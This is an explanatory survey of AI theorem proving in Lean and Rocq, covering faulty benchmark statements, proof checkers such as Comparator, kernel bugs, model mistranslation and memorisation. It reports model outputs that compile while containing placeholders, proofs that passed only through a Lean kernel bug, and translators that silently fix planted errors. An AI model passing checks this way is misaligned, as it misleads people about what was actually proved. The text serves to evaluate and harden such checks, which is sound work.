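AI systems now find new proofs as well as formalising them. Tan reports that Harmonic's Aristotle system found and formalised proofs of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, including numbers 728 and 1026. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. One proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Under the full hypothesis, every nontrivial zero has a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's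 result, which has a Lean version, rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8.

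## What a machine-checked proof does not establish

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has checked only that the proof is valid. Other software can check whether the proved statement matches the one the prover was given. Whether the given statement means what people intended is a matter of judgement, although models and further proofs can help.

### A valid proof of a useless theorem

Here is a Lean theorem with a valid proof:

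```
def IsPeriod (w : ℕ → ℕ) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, w (i + N) = w i

theorem period_is_42 (w : ℕ → ℕ) (N : ℕ) (pos : 0 < N)
    (period : IsPeriod w N)
    (least : ∀ M < N, ¬ IsPeriod w M) : N = 42 :=
  (least 0 pos (fun _ => rfl)).elim
```

N is a period of the sequence w if moving N places along never changes the value. Lean accepts the proof of this theorem, which seems to state that the smallest period of any repeating sequence is 42, even though 0, 1, 0, 1, … has smallest period 2. The proof passes because the definition makes 0 a period of every sequence, since moving zero places changes nothing. The assumption `least`, that no number below N is a period, can therefore never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, but the theorem applies to no sequence. Requiring periods to be positive would correct the definition, and the proof would then fail.

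In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found an impossible assumption of this kind in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems.

Small slips can also make a formal statement false. *Maestro* (2026) gives an example from PutnamBench, where the task was to prove that f(1/2) is irrational for a certain power series f. The formal statement contained `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The series diverges at 1, and Lean gives divergent sums the value 0, so the statement meant that 0 is irrational.

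Sometimes the English statement omits a condition that the formal one needs. Textbooks state that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a Lean version must also require the set to be nonempty, which mathematicians take for granted. The empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could attain a maximum.

### Checking the proof and the statement it proves

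A file can compile without proving what it was supposed to prove. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 worked on 244 miniF2F problems with only the Rocq compiler as a tool. It proved 198 correctly (81%). Another 20 files compiled but were not valid proofs, mostly because they contained placeholders. Counting them would have raised the score to 89%.

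Careful evaluations therefore check three things besides compilation:

- The theorem, and every definition it depends on, is the same as in the original task.
- No placeholder remains, either in the proof or in any lemma it uses.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, automates these checks. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator takes a trusted file that states the theorem with a placeholder for its proof, and a second file that contains the submission. It builds both in a sandbox that limits their access to the rest of the computer. It then compares the statements and definitions, checks the axioms and runs the proof through the kernel again. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends Comparator whenever a proof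 might be malicious, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

Because a kernel may have bugs, Comparator can also use additional, independently written kernels. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe a bug, fixed on 28 July, that could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, another independent checker, can verify all of mathlib, and work on it exposed another bug in Lean.

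Such bugs have affected published results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, that passed only because of a fault in an older version of Lean.

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need an extra check. "The set of all solutions" is a formally correct answer to any equation, but it only restates the question. Comparator can't detect this, so its developers advise having a person or another program review the answer to every such problem.

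### Errors in benchmark statements

None of these checks would catch a mistake in the statement the agent was originally given to prove, and such mistakes are common. Logical Intelligence's Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and found counterexamples to 15 of the formal statements before it reached a full score. *Maestro* reports 22 false statements across several benchmarks, including 11 about software. One came from a research paper that was itself wrong.

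ProofNet, the set of undergraduate exercises on which ReProver was tested, has many more errors. According to *Ground False*, an audit of 367 ProofNet statements found that 104 were false. Another 100 were not false but differed from the original exercises, so more than half were unfaithful.

Automatic checks find only some of these errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checks certified a defect, such as a false statement or an impossible assumption. Half of these came from ProverBench, which declared 199 statements as axioms instead of leaving them to be proved. The checks certified only five defects in the original ProofNet.

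An error in a statement can raise or lower a prover's score. False statements lower the score because no prover can prove them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems that two provers had failed, and one prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. Statements that are easier than the original problem raise the score.

For miniF2F, the second effect was larger. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, corrected more than 300 of its 488 formal statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with 32 attempts per problem, did as follows on the test set:

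| Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that were unprovable | 0 | 5 |
| 40 that were somewhat too easy | 36 | 29 |
| 45 that were much too easy | 37 | 27 |
| All 244 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell from 82.0% to 74.2%. On a second corrected version, which also makes the prover choose among the original competition's answers or find the answer itself, the scores were 64.4% and 72.5%.

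Mistakes in formal statements are hardest to notice when the problem is open, because there is no known proof to compare the statement with. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a growing collection of open problems in Lean, uses regular AI runs partly to find wrong statements. *h1* describes one from this collection, a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It left out the assumption that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Without this assumption the statement is false, and there is now a counterexample in Lean.

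A prover may also solve the wrong problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Harmonic's Aristotle proved the formal version of Erdős problem 124. That version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### How often models mistranslate mathematics

People wrote many of these faulty statements. Models that translate mathematics into Lean make similar mistakes, very often at research level. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, had agents translate 178 advanced theorems together with their proofs. With the best agent, Claude Code using Opus 4.8 and Numina-Lean-Agent, 61.8% of the translations compiled (110 files), but only 11.2% (about 20) also stated the intended theorem.

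To check whether a formal translation matches the original theorem, Han and colleagues prepared simpler consequences of each theorem, called shadows, that together imply it. For the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, one shadow could be that such a product exists, and another that there is only one. A translation must imply both shadows, so one that omits uniqueness fails. The shadows together must also imply the translation, which rules out added claims.

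Any two proved theorems logically imply each other, because one can prove either without using the other. The test is still useful because Han and colleagues wrote the proofs of these implications in advance, and most are very short. These proofs normally work only if the translation has the expected content. The test's results agreed with expert judgements in 98.8% of cases.

*The Faithfulness Gap* reports a lower error rate from a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, in which 19% of a model's translations changed the meaning.

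Models have particular trouble translating incorrect mathematics, because they tend to correct it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Some of the Lean code would not compile until the system had fixed the student's mistake, so Lean could no longer detect it.

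Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, planted errors in proofs to test whether models would translate them faithfully into Lean. For example, a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 might now say 2x = 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, but the seven models often restored the 14. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses a similar idea to estimate, without a reference translation, how often models do this. If the translation of a deliberately invalid step can be proved in Lean, the translation is probably unfaithful.

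Using another model to judge translations is convenient but risky. Ospanov and colleagues found that the translator Herald scored 97.5% on miniF2F when a model judged its translations, but 62.7% when human experts did. The figures may not be fully comparable, since Herald made up to 128 attempts per problem and the experts looked only at the first one that compiled.

### AIProver: what Lean checks and what it leaves to a judge

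Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, describe a system that translates research-level theorems and proofs into Lean. They want each translation to have four properties:

| Property | How they check it |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | Lean |
| The proof is complete, without placeholders | Lean |
| The formal theorem means the same as the original | Judge models |
| The formal proof follows the original argument | Not scored |

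The last two require comparing the Lean file with text in ordinary language, so they need a judge. Jana and colleagues do not score whether the proof follows the original argument, because they know of no reliable way to check it.

The test of AIProver used 771 theorems, 700 of them from the library of Mizar, another proof assistant. For those 700, two judge models each compared the Lean theorem with the Mizar version, and an English translation of the Lean theorem with the English source. All four verdicts had to be positive. Each system had four attempts per theorem.

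| System | Lean accepts the file | Complete proof of the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100.0% | 79.8% |

The agents mostly failed because they had stated a different theorem. Unfinished proofs account for very little of the gap between the columns. For instance, Claude Code's figure is 41.9% whether or not placeholders are allowed.

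AIProver's training gives a higher reward for an unfinished proof of the right theorem (0.50) than for a complete proof of the wrong one (0.30). A correct Lean version of the theorem is available during training, so automatic tactics can test whether it and the agent's statement imply each other.

The test results depend on the judges, which may be too lenient, as Herald's was. A model wrote most of the English sources from the formal versions, so the English may be more explicit than that of a typical research paper.

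### Verified software can still crash

For software, the formal statement specifies what the program should do. A proof shows only that the program meets that specification, assuming that everything the program relies on behaves as modelled.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a case from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. By itself, this is a weak specification, since a program that copied the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

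A Claude agent then ran lean-zip more than 105 million times on unusual and malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere. The archive reader, which nobody had verified, crashed on a small file marked as containing an enormous amount of data. The other bug was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

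The post compares this with a 2011 test of CompCert, which found no bugs in the verified optimisations but some in the unverified front end.

### Proofs that the model may have seen

A memorised proof is as valid as any other, but it is poor evidence that a model could prove a new theorem. Many benchmark problems and their solutions are public, so a model's success rate may partly measure memorisation.

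Developers can search their training data for test problems. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports finding and removing 29 of 2,137 test problems (1.4%). The search ignored details such as theorem names but otherwise counted only exact matches, so reworded copies could remain. Users of a commercial model usually cannot search its training data.

Another approach is to compare a model's proofs with the published ones. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) found exact matches in two public Coq projects, hs-to-coq and Verdi. The matching proofs in hs-to-coq were all short, so they could be coincidences, but in Verdi some longer proofs apparently also matched, which is harder to explain by chance.

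*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* looked for the same effect in seL4, an operating-system kernel with public proofs. The model's version resembled the original less when the proof was longer, which the paper takes as evidence against memorisation. But longer proofs are harder to recall exactly, so the model may still have memorised parts of them.

Changing the problems is a more direct test of whether models have seen them before. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that the share of miniF2F problems that no tested model solved rose from 9.0% to 13.9% when the statements were altered, though some of the altered problems may be harder. Ospanov and colleagues also found that two specialised translators did worse on the corrected miniF2F than on the original, while the general-purpose model o4-mini did better. They suspect that the specialised models had seen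 the original statements.

Problem dates can help as well. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three models' scores on competition problems from before and after each model's training data ended. All three scored higher on the older problems, with the largest difference, 14.4%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, results varied between competitions, and the difficulty of each competition also changes from year to year.

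The safest test uses material that did not exist when the model was trained. Kasibatla and colleagues did this with three of Cobblestone's four test sets. Zhou and colleagues also tested RAIN on Parcas, a Rocq project that first appeared online on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model they used. The model cannot have memorised Parcas's proofs from the public repository, but it may have seen similar ones in older projects.
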